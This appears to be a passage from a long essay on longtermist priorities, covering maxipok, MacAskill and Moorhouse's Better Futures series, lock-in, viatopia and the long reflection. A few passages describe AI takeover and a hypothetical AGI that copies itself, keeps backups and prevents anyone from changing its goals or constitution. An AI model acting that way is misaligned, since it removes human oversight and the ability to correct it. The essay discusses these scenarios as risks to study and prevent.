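The *Against Maxipok* commenter who expected some moral preferences to converge also thought that dividing resources might support Dichotomy. If thousands of groups settle space, their differences will largely average out, so most surviving futures will have similar value. With 10,000 independent groups, each with a 50% chance of good values, the good share will nearly always fall between 49% and 51%. The commenter inferred that this average would be hard to influence. That doesn't follow, because anything that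 raised every group's chance to 51% would raise the expected share by one percentage point. It would probably have to act before the groups separated, through the rules for dividing space or the values they took with them.

People can also be unsure whether Dichotomy is true. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to Dichotomy, on which any future without catastrophe is worth 1. She gives the other 40% to a view on which such a future is worth 0.5 on average, and better institutions would raise that to 0.55. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90%, improving institutions has an expected gain of 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.018. Raising that chance by one percentage point has an expected gain of 0.01 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.008. So if the two projects take the same resources, she should improve institutions, even though she thinks Dichotomy is probably true.

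This calculation treats a good future as roughly equally important on both views. MacAskill and Assadi admit that the answer could change if Dichotomy came with much higher stakes. If a good future were worth 10 on that view, the extra point of survival would gain 0.062 and would be the better option. But they doubt that stakes can be reliably compared between moral theories. Someone who follows whichever theory has the higher stakes also has to consider theories with stakes a thousand or a billion times higher still. Unless she finds these proportionately less likely, her decision will depend on the most extreme theory she can think of.

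### What could last

Maxipok can also be defended without Dichotomy. Wars, dictatorships and changes in values have all seemed momentous at the time, but the effects of most have faded. If the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, people can change the long-term future only by preventing extinction. MacAskill and Assadi observe that this would support the narrower rule of maximising the chance that some civilisation originating from humans survives. An AI takeover that killed everyone might not violate this rule, because the AI would carry on a civilisation that humans had started. The rule would give little reason to align AI with human values, which Toby Ord, a philosopher who supports work on existential risk, ranks as the highest priority.

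They also think the future may differ from the past. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways lock-in could last.

The first involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Human rulers die, and their successors reinterpret the laws. An AGI assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places, and compare its current goals with its original ones. It could also stop anyone from changing the constitution.

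The second involves space, where star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack because attackers would struggle to hit a target light years away. Defenders could also surround themselves with dust or threaten to destroy whatever an invader wanted. Groups might then keep the territory they were first to claim, along with the values they brought to it.

Even a short-lived regime could matter if it lasted until one of these became possible. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses that time to secure twenty more, and obtains AGI within those twenty.

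The same commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that an AGI would behave the same way for ever, even if its values were fixed. It would keep learning, and new evidence might change how it understood the concepts in its instructions. It might also sometimes act at random, which could give people a chance to escape its control.

Small chances of escape add up over a billion years. Suppose the world government has a 1% chance of collapsing in any century, after which civilisation fully recovers. It would last about 10,000 years on average, and a 5% loss over that period would be trivial next to a 1% risk of losing everything. For the loss to match the risk, the government would have to last about 200 million years on average, with about a one in two million chance of collapse per century. No human institution has come close to that. The case against maxipok therefore depends on technology making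 institutions far more durable, or on the recovery never being complete.

MacAskill and Assadi recommend preparing for lock-in by influencing when it happens and what it contains. Governments could temporarily ban claims on resources in space, or write important treaties so that they expire unless countries renew them. They could also prevent any one country or company from controlling AGI. MacAskill and Assadi also recommend looking beyond existential risk to what they call "grand challenges", events where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

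### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt thought it was a "type error" to call maxipok false (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, on the Forum). Maxipok is a heuristic, a rule people use because it usually gives good answers, and Bostrom himself described it as at best a rule of thumb. One bad answer in an imaginary case doesn't refute such a rule. Critics would have to show that some other rule works better in practice.

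MacAskill and Assadi had replaced Bostrom's wording with the more exact claim that, in decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action with near-best overall impact also has close to near-best existential impact. "Near-best" might mean 90% of the largest possible impact, and "close to near-best" 88%. Cotton-Barratt doubted that he would have accepted this claim even when he broadly agreed with maxipok. He agreed that MacAskill and Assadi had suggested some better things to do, but not that they had shown people would do more good by pursuing them.

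That is a fair defence of a modest maxipok, but it weakens the case for giving existential risk priority over everything else, because a rule of thumb has exceptions and people who use it need some way to recognise them. Cotton-Barratt himself has argued against making maxipok a guiding principle for nearly everyone who wants to do good impartially.

Cotton-Barratt also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins that predictably move civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes, so people following maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. If the world government destroyed 95% of later value instead of 5%, forming it would reduce the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to zero, and maxipok would give the right answer. He accepted that there could be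 exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

Nobody knows how many possible lock-ins would reduce the future's value by 5% and how many by 95%. People who rely on this reply would have to judge how good each kind of locked-in society would be before they knew whether maxipok required preventing it. Those judgements would take much of the same moral knowledge that aiming for the best requires, and needing that knowledge is what made aiming for the best so difficult.

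Another defence of maxipok is that rivals can agree on it. One commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree to avoid actions that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The commenter feared that abandoning maxipok would lead towards "pivotal acts", in which one actor settles the future for everyone.

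This is Popper's point about shared evils, applied to the largest evil. But the Baruch Plan failed even though neither side wanted a nuclear war, so agreeing on what to avoid doesn't guarantee agreement on how to avoid it. People can also agree more easily on avoiding extinction than on avoiding other existential catastrophes. Everyone loses if humanity dies out, whereas a government that hopes to rule the world permanently may not see its own victory as a catastrophe. Some of the measures that MacAskill and Assadi suggest also don't require agreement on which future to aim for. Rivals who disagree about how to divide space could still agree to wait before claiming it, if each fears that another will get there first.

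## Better Futures: the case that good enough falls far short

The case against maxipok grows stronger the more value a surviving civilisation is likely to miss. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays he wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill argues that such a civilisation will probably miss most of the value it could achieve. He puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects the future after that to be worth less than a tenth of the best feasible one.

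### Survival times flourishing

As in the analysis of maxipok, the expected value of the future is the product of two factors. Here, the first is Surviving (*S*), the chance that nothing this century leaves the future almost worthless. The second is Flourishing (*F*), the average value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, illustrates the model with survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%.

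| | Surviving | Flourishing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 0.08 |
| Remove all risk to survival | 100% | 10% | 0.10 |
| Improve flourishing slightly | 80% | 12.5% | 0.10 |
| Make every surviving future the best feasible one | 80% | 100% | 0.80 |

Raising flourishing by 2.5 percentage points does as much good as removing the entire 20% risk of catastrophe. Solving the survival problem completely would gain 0.02, and solving the flourishing problem completely would gain 0.72, which is 36 times as much. In general the ratio is

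*S*(1 − *F*) / *F*(1 − *S*),

which is above 1 whenever *S* is larger than *F*. Someone who puts survival at 10% and flourishing at 50% gets a ratio of one ninth, so for them survival is the larger problem. In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely.

Much also depends on what counts as surviving. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to the series, defines a future as almost worthless only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A permanent dictatorship worth 1% of the best feasible future would therefore count as survival, although Bostrom would surely call it an existential catastrophe. Suppose flourishing is 10% because one surviving future in ten is close to the best and the other nine are worth very little. With an 80% chance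 of surviving, humanity would then have only about an 8% chance of an OK outcome, and someone following maxipok would work on many of the same problems as MacAskill.

Worlds that are more likely to survive may also flourish more. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. The averages are again 20% and 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world they saved was badly run, so the future they saved is worth only 1.9% on average. Forethought also gives an argument for the opposite correlation. If capable AI needs very little computing power, an AI takeover is more likely, but a given amount of computing power could support more value if humanity avoids a takeover.

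### What a utopia might lack

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) explain why they expect flourishing to be so low. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On their scale, that future has a value of 1 and near-term extinction has a value of 0. A near-best future, or eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9, and a mostly great one at least 0.5.

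The value of any other future on this scale is the probability *p* at which having that future for certain is as good as a gamble that leads to the best feasible future with probability *p* and to extinction otherwise. Crossing 0.5 or 0.9 adds no extra value, so going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. These thresholds are only labels for futures, unlike a satisficer's threshold, which is the point where she stops looking for something better.

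Moorhouse and MacAskill then describe a "Common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are alive at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. Science advances safely, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Most people would probably call this good enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could still fall far short of the best future, in ways its inhabitants might never notice.

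One possible flaw is the size of the population. On the total view in population ethics, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive critical level, and a life below that level makes things worse. Suppose the critical level is 10, and a society can use its resources to support either of two populations.

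| People | Wellbeing of each | Value on the total view | Value on the critical-level view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 100 | 10 trillion | 9 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 5 | 50 trillion | −50 trillion |

On the total view, choosing the smaller population loses four fifths of the available value. On the critical-level view, the larger population is worse than having nobody. Either choice is a disaster on one of the views, even though the people living with the result could be content.

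Society could also go wrong in how it treats digital beings (minds that run on computers), which might greatly outnumber humans. If people own digital beings as they own software today, those beings may be much worse off than they could have been. If digital beings get the vote, they could soon outvote humans, and anyone who thinks human values are especially important might count that as losing nearly everything.

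People also disagree about what wellbeing is. A future full of minds in constant bliss, with no knowledge or friendship, would be superb if only conscious experience matters and close to worthless if knowledge and friendship are essential. The disagreement has little practical effect today, because money, health and education improve people's lives on either view. But a society that could design its members' minds would have to choose between the two views.

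Space raises a similar problem. If whoever arrives first can claim a star system, a few owners may end up with nearly everything. If everyone alive gets an equal share, many may waste theirs. Some environmentalists might want to leave almost all of space untouched, while other people would see a lifeless planet as a missed chance for billions of good lives.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people, sometimes including the victims, have often failed to notice terrible wrongs in their own societies. They think the same is happening now, with tens of billions of farmed animals living in misery every year. They also list moral views on which the present world is a catastrophe, from religious conservatism to socialism. These points are less persuasive to someone who thinks wealth and freedom are nearly all that matters. That person can agree that the present is deeply flawed and reply that Common-sense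 utopia would fix those flaws.

### Value as a product

One bad choice could ruin an otherwise excellent future if value is the product of several factors. Suppose ten things have to go well, and a future scores 0.8 out of 1 on each. That future is worth 0.8 if its value is the average of the scores, but only about 0.11 (0.8¹⁰) if its value is their product. For a future with nine perfect scores and one score of 0.1, the average is 0.91 but the product is only 0.1.

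Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with a person whose life is going well in every respect except that she has severe depression. In their version of the model, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, while the best one in a thousand is worth at least 0.48.

Multiplication models the effect of some flaws better than others. Total wellbeing is the number of lives multiplied by their average wellbeing, so if either is very low, the total is too. But if half the stars are wasted, the lives around the other half are as good as before, so one group's mistake doesn't spoil what another group achieves.

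The result also changes if the factors rise and fall together. Suppose each of the ten factors has an 80% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are 1 is about 11%. If one cause, such as how well society makes decisions, determines all of them, the chance is 80%. The average for each factor is the same in both cases, but the expected value of the future is more than seven times as high in the second.

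Fragility could also undermine the case for trying to improve flourishing. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, pointed out that if value depends on very many factors, people who fix a few will still get most of them wrong. If value is the product of a hundred factors, each at 0.8, the future is worth about 0.0000000002, and perfecting one factor adds almost nothing. With ten factors, perfecting one raises the value from 0.107 to 0.134. The commenter concluded that there is far more to gain from preventing disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship, in worlds where things would otherwise go right. MacAskill replied that the best opportunities may be where value depends on about five factors, or where society has already got all but one of them right.

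### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a more systematic argument that doesn't depend on counting factors. They ask how common mostly-great futures would be if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. Such futures would be very rare on a "fussy" moral view, say under 1%, but common on an "easygoing" one.

They begin with unbounded views, which place no limit on how much value there can be. They think the most plausible of these are linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest unused would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value.

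That society would also have to use its resources extremely well. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than nearly all others, much as a few cities and fortunes are far larger than the rest. If the best use produced 100 times as much value as ordinary happy lives from the same resources, a universe full of ordinary happy lives would achieve only 1% of the possible value.

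Their direct evidence for this is thin. They quote the philosopher Bertrand Russell's claim that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, but they doubt he would have. They also cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Such reports come from human brains, which are all much alike, so they are weak evidence about the minds an advanced civilisation could create. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that uncertainty supports their side. If someone thinks the best use has only a 10% chance of being 1,000 times as good as ordinary happiness, and a 90% chance of being equally good, they should expect it to be about 100 times as good.

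Unbounded views have a serious problem of their own. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is vastly better than a guarantee of Common-sense utopia. A cap on value would avoid this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most capped views are fussy too:

- **A cap on the value of the whole universe.** The universe probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, so humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises in nearly a straight line, just as a billionaire's second extra dollar is worth about as much to her as the first. The view is therefore fussy for the same reasons as a linear one.
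- **A cap on what humanity contributes, counting good and bad separately.** Suppose a utopia around one star is enough to get halfway to the cap. By symmetry, one star system full of misery gets halfway to the equivalent limit on badness. A civilisation that fills all 10²² reachable stars, one of them with misery, can then achieve at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- **A cap on what humanity contributes, after subtracting the bad from the good.** This view is easygoing, because a large amount of good can make up for some bad. But suppose millions of galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out a million galaxies of misery. Adding a single utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

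A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggested multiplying average welfare by a function of population that levels off as the population grows. This avoids the sudden jump, because one more happy galaxy barely changes either factor. The reply was that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed such a view and that it would probably favour near-term extinction. The view limits how good a future can be but not how bad, so even a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one.

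Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that only a narrow range of views is easygoing, and that those views are not very plausible. But the number of fussy views is poor evidence that one of them is right, much as counting futures is a poor way to estimate their probability. Every option has consequences that are hard to accept. Someone who is more confident that Common-sense utopia would be nearly ideal than that the principles against it are right could reasonably keep an easygoing view despite its paradoxes.

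### The 60–40 gamble

A 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, which is more than any future that falls short of mostly great. If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, people should therefore prefer that gamble to a guarantee of any one of many truly wonderful futures. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* they also compare Common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best case and a 90% chance of extinction. They admit that their intuitions strongly favour the utopia, but conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

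The gamble follows from the definition of value. Saying that a future is worth less than half as much as the best one means that a 50–50 gamble between the best one and extinction would be better. The gamble therefore can't refute the view on its own, but it does show how much someone is claiming when they put flourishing at 10%.

It also shows that listing what a utopia lacks doesn't establish a low figure. Someone can agree that the best future contains a thousand times as much happiness, knowledge and love as Common-sense utopia, and still prefer the utopia for certain to an 80% chance of the best. For her the utopia is worth more than 0.8. If she thinks that surviving civilisations usually reach such a utopia, survival and flourishing are both about 80%, and the two problems are equally large. MacAskill's factor of 36 then disappears, even though she agrees with him about what the best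 future would contain. I think this is the weakest point in the argument, because readers may accept a figure of 10% without noticing the gamble it commits them to.

Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish hoping for an outcome from choosing it, and do not say that anyone should choose to gamble. They note that someone could think the gamble better and still think it very wrong to take such risks on other people's behalf. MacAskill likewise says he doesn't claim people should always maximise the good, whatever the means.

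Being unsure about the right moral view doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose someone gives equal weight to three moral views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on one of them and 0.8 on the other two. The average is about 0.53, so she should slightly prefer a 54% chance of the best future to a guarantee of Common-sense utopia. But this assumes that the difference between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views.

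Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much that assumption matters by comparing a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90% chance of Common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. Under that assumption, the safe option is far better. When they put the views on a common scale by comparing them in pairs, the ambitious option is far better. Under a third method, the safe option is only slightly better.

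They avoid firm conclusions but lean towards giving unbounded views more influence when every option is better than extinction. This is in some tension with the doubts MacAskill and Assadi raised about comparing stakes between moral theories, in a case where higher stakes would have favoured maxipok.

### People alive today, and people who suffer

A future worth a tiny fraction of the best one can still be wonderful. Moorhouse warns that describing a future as worth 0.001% of the best can make it sound barren, even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything humanity has enjoyed so far. MacAskill makes a related comparison with Cockaigne, the medieval myth of a land where food is plentiful and everyone stays young. A medieval peasant might think that people in rich countries today already live there, yet those people can easily see how much better their societies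 could be.

Hurka distinguishes an absolute threshold for a good enough outcome from a comparative one, which depends on how good the best available outcome is. Common-sense utopia passes any ordinary absolute threshold but may fail a comparative one. Someone who cares about the absolute level can accept everything Moorhouse and MacAskill say about distant galaxies and still not want to risk much for a better future.

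People alive today have particular reason to be cautious. Most of them could have nearly everything they want in Common-sense utopia, and a larger population or better use of distant stars might do little for them, whereas the 60–40 gamble gives them a 40% chance of dying. Suppose half of what matters is how things go for existing people and the other half is long-run value. If the utopia gives existing people 95% of the possible benefit but achieves almost no long-run value, it is worth about 0.48. If surviving typically led to that result, MacAskill's factor of 36 would fall to about 4. MacAskill says he leaves out obvious reasons for preventing a catastrophe, such as not wanting to die or lose loved ones, and that these still matter morally.

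People most concerned with suffering have a different objection. The review *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that a product of factors between 0 and 1 can never be negative, but a civilisation could spread suffering animals across space or mistreat digital beings on a vast scale. Suppose one in ten futures in which humanity survives has a value of −1, as bad as the best is good, and the other nine average 0.1. The overall average is then −0.01, so survival is slightly worse than extinction, and greater human power could do harm.

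MacAskill accepts that preventing extreme suffering might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on what can be done about it. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, he estimates that suffering should get roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. He still suspects that achieving more of the possible good is the higher priority, because he expects civilisations to miss opportunities for happiness more often than they create suffering.

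### Can anyone improve flourishing?

MacAskill considers the strongest argument against his view to be tractability, or how much progress extra effort would bring. With survival at 80% and flourishing at 10%, one more percentage point of flourishing is worth eight times as much as one more point of survival. If the point of flourishing is more than eight times as hard to gain, the effort should go to survival.

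There are good reasons to expect work on flourishing to be harder than work on preventing catastrophe. Most people want to live, and Forethought estimates that Americans would together be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people feel as strongly about whether society will make a subtle moral mistake in a thousand years. One company or country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules for space or digital beings usually need many governments to agree. Work on flourishing may also take years to produce results, and superintelligence may exist by then.

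*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also questions whether people can predict which actions would help. For example, a space treaty signed now might prevent a better one that superintelligent advisers could help write later.

Forethought replies that work on AI takeover seemed just as hopeless a decade ago, until early research and new organisations made it practical. People can also start with smaller versions of later problems. Governments will soon have to decide who owns resources mined from asteroids, and AI companies already choose what values to give their systems. But these examples don't show that early choices will last, or that today's researchers can tell which ones will help.

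Forethought guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times more neglected, so the two roughly cancel out. It also estimates that flourishing is about 100 times as large a problem. Taken at face value, these figures would make flourishing a much higher priority, yet Forethought claims only that it is at least a comparable one. That seems wise, since the first two figures are guesses and the third depends on how readers feel about gambles with extinction.

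### Who is supposed to optimise

None of this requires people today to choose the ideal future. MacAskill thinks they should assume they have almost no idea what it would look like. He also thinks committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake, and notes that some 20th-century utopian movements did extraordinary harm.

MacAskill and Moorhouse leave the optimising to a later society that knows more. Even a narrow target may be likely to be reached if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft, which are common because engineers set out to build them, even though very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine. Whether later people will aim at the right target depends on moral convergence and trade, and they have doubts about both.

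For now, MacAskill wants humanity to move towards viatopia, a state from which a later society could find a near-best future. People today can therefore look for a good enough position to continue from, without accepting good enough as the final aim. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that a society that worries too much about moral error could become so controlling or risk-averse that it stifles the freedom and openness it needs to improve.

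## The long reflection and viatopia: acting carefully now, choosing later

If people today know too little to choose the best future, they can leave the choice to a later society that knows more. Their task is then to make sure that society comes to exist and is free to choose. Toby Ord set out the best-known plan of this kind in his book *The Precipice* (2020).

### Safety first, then reflection

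Ord's plan has three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. It then enters the long reflection, when people work out what they want before doing anything that could settle much of the future for good. Humanity sets out to achieve its potential only after that. Genetically improving human biology is one of Ord's examples of a step that might have to wait.

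MacAskill once imagined ten billion people spending 10,000 years on the debate. He reasoned that Aristotle was brilliant and cared deeply about ethics, yet defended slavery, so people today are probably making mistakes just as bad. Felix Stocker, a critic of the idea, quotes this argument in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020).

Over a billion equally valuable years, a 10,000-year delay for reflection would lose only one part in 100,000 of the future's value. The reflection would make up for this loss if it raised the average value of the future from 10% of the best feasible value to just over 10.0001%. But the loss is far more serious for someone who dies waiting for a treatment that the reflection has delayed.

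Security has to come first because even a small risk builds up over such a long time.

| Risk of catastrophe per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16% | About 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

Ord put the risk at about one in 100 for the twentieth century and one in six for the twenty-first. Even at the lower rate, humanity would probably not live to finish a 10,000-year debate.

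### A society that keeps correcting itself

Owen Cotton-Barratt doubts that reflection has to be a separate stage. His argument starts with the planning horizon, which is how far ahead people can make specific plans, usually less than twenty years. Beyond the foresight horizon, perhaps a thousand years away and much closer if technology speeds up, they can hardly predict the effects of their actions.

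The exceptions are conditions that last. Extinction is one, and Cotton-Barratt compares it to a basin that nothing climbs out of. He thinks there is also a good basin, which he calls good reflective governance. A society in it makes decisions well enough to notice and correct its errors, and takes care to pass on decision-making that is at least as good. He argues that a great future requires many correct decisions, which nobody would get right by luck, so if humanity reaches one, some process must have been making good decisions systematically.

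A simple model shows why correction can matter more than the starting point. Suppose that in each generation a society corrects 20% of its mistaken moral beliefs and abandons 2% of its correct ones. If it starts with 30% of its beliefs right, it has 43% right after one generation and 86% after ten. In the long run it settles at

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02) = 91%,

wherever it started. If it abandons correct beliefs at the same rate as it corrects mistaken ones, perhaps because new technology keeps making old answers obsolete, it settles at 50%. A mistake that nobody is allowed to question stays for good.

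Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the values people give to AI. An AI that reflects on morality in a somewhat mistaken way may still correct its mistakes, but it is more likely to keep a somewhat mistaken moral view if it is given one directly. It may therefore be easier to give AI a good way of reflecting than a good set of values.

Cotton-Barratt nevertheless warns against committing to any particular version yet, because nobody knows what good reflection requires. A thoughtful dictatorship could also reflect forever and miss what matters. He worries more about leaving out an essential ingredient than about including too many, since people who reflect well can discard what they don't need. For now he would encourage truth-seeking, cooperation and sincerity, which make a good outcome more likely without fixing the details.

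*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* prioritizes AI systems that negotiate for people, or that act as witnesses both sides can trust to keep their secrets. Cotton-Barratt wants people to hand decisions over to AI slowly, if at all, and after many people have become better at thinking and coordinating. If eight billion people can't agree on a settlement, he would prefer one among 100,000 people to one among 100.

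### Viatopia as a waystation

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia, his broader term for a society on track for a near-best future. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) compares viatopia to a waystation, which people can aim for before they know their final destination. Travellers lost in the wilderness can head for higher ground to get a better view, and a teenager with no career in mind can still see the point of a good education.

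To describe viatopia, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill proposes similar goods for whole societies, including material abundance, scientific knowledge, technology, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

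A society could have all of these and still head in a bad direction, so MacAskill adds conditions for steering. Many futures should remain possible. People should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. Collective decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value, and these arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional.

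Some items on the list conflict. New technology can raise the risk of catastrophe, and institutions that are hard to overturn may also be hard to improve. A society that cannot maximize every item would need a threshold for each, much as Simon's job seeker sets one for salary and another for climate.

One commenter on the essay asked how aiming for viatopia differs in practice from piecemeal reform, since reformers already want wealth, knowledge and peace. The difference is clearest where nobody is suffering yet. If a company claims an asteroid, a piecemeal reformer has no urgent evil to fight, but someone aiming for viatopia has a reason to object if the claim could grow into permanent control of space.

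The same commenter thought that competitive markets might be a good form of viatopia, as long as governments broke up monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that economic theory guarantees less than people think. A market without failures reaches a point where nobody can gain unless someone else loses, but that could mean a wonderful life for one person and misery for eight billion. He said a good outcome would depend heavily on redistribution, and the commenter agreed. Leaving the future to people's free choices therefore still requires deciding how to divide resources among them. Another commenter, David Mathers, complained that the essay left out concentrated wealth and power.

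MacAskill promised later essays on what viatopia might look like in practice. Within three weeks he had published on world government, an international project to develop AGI and a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion, according to the publication list on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page. These institutions could help a society reach viatopia or prevent it from doing so.

### Postponing irreversible choices

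*How to Make the Future Better* lists concrete measures, with the caveat that many may prove misguided or even harmful. Several would postpone choices that people might otherwise make too early.

One option is to put an expiry date in every major new law or institution, so that it lapses unless governments renew it. This postpones the choice of permanent rules, which AI might one day be able to enforce indefinitely. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements. Talks on permanent ones started five years later and took four years. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

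The drawback is that good rules can lapse too. If governments have a 90% chance of renewing a good treaty every twenty years and a 50% chance of renewing a bad one, then after five votes the good treaty has a 59% chance of still being in force and the bad one has a 3% chance. That is a useful filter, but it favors bad rules if the people who profit from them control the vote. Twenty years could also be too long. At ten times the normal pace of technology, it would bring two centuries' worth of change, so Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after computers have done a certain amount of work.

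MacAskill and Assadi also recommend that governments delay claims on space. This would postpone decisions about who gets to use the Sun's energy and who gets the resources beyond the solar system. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so whoever captured it first could turn a brief lead into permanent dominance. Nearly all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system. A treaty could forbid claims on them without international agreement, or rules could take effect only once the space economy reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

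Waiting would use up little of a galaxy's lifetime, but it could spoil the chance of a fair bargain. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* includes the argument that the gain from a power-sharing deal shrinks over time. In one example, two countries compete for all the resources in space, and each values a share *s* at √*s*, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before.

| Chance that the leading country wins everything | Smallest share the leader would accept | Smallest share its rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
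|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | Nothing |

If each country values a share of space at the square root of its size, it would accept a guaranteed quarter in place of an even chance at everything, because √0.25 = 0.5. Once the winner is clear, it has no reason to share. Governments could avoid much of this loss by agreeing early on how to divide space while still forbidding anyone to claim it, but that would settle part of what they had hoped to leave open.

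Temporary rules could also cover the rights of AI systems. A society might never be able to take back voting rights it had given them, and making them permanent property could lock in mistreatment. A law with an expiry date postpones both decisions. The delay may harm the AI systems, since any that can suffer will do so under the temporary rules. The systems' owners may also grow used to the profits and resist changing the rules.

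Other measures would postpone the choice of who holds power. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and armies could buy AI from several suppliers so that no single company could control all of their systems. But more suppliers would mean more organisations with dangerous technology, and Forethought warns that some measures against autocracy could contribute to an arms race. Slowing AI development would postpone many choices at once.

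### Hanson's objection

All these measures require someone to stop people from acting early. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) that a long reflection would require vastly more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Within a few decades, many small choices can add up to a change that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, people can reshape a city around cars without a vote, simply by buying cars and moving to the suburbs. Hanson thinks that preventing all such changes for centuries would require something that deserved the name "world government".

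He also fears that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a static society and come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going, and an institution set up to prevent lock-in would end up causing it. Suppose there were a hundred groups, each with a 95% chance of agreeing to stop, and any of them could refuse. If they decided independently, there would be about a 0.6% chance that all of them agreed.

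In 2026 Ord called this a straw man. Neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over, only holding back radical steps such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. Ord doesn't want a formal structure for the reflection either, partly because it could get people stuck. In *The Precipice* he had hoped that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough, and warned that a world with a single point of control might lock in bad values.

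This answers Hanson's worry about a ban on nearly everything, but people would still need to decide which steps are radical. A participant in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the essay, gave the example of a cure for ageing, asking whether a society could fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120 for the next few thousand years. Letting people live longer might be hard to reverse, but hardly anyone would agree to die so that others could keep debating it.

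Another participant suggested allowing changes that are very hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse. Hanson replied that reversibility depends on how much people are willing to sacrifice and how well they can coordinate, and that if they would sacrifice anything, perhaps only extinction is irreversible. He is right that there is no sharp line, but a society can still treat a building that would take ten years to replace differently from a star system that nobody could ever win back.

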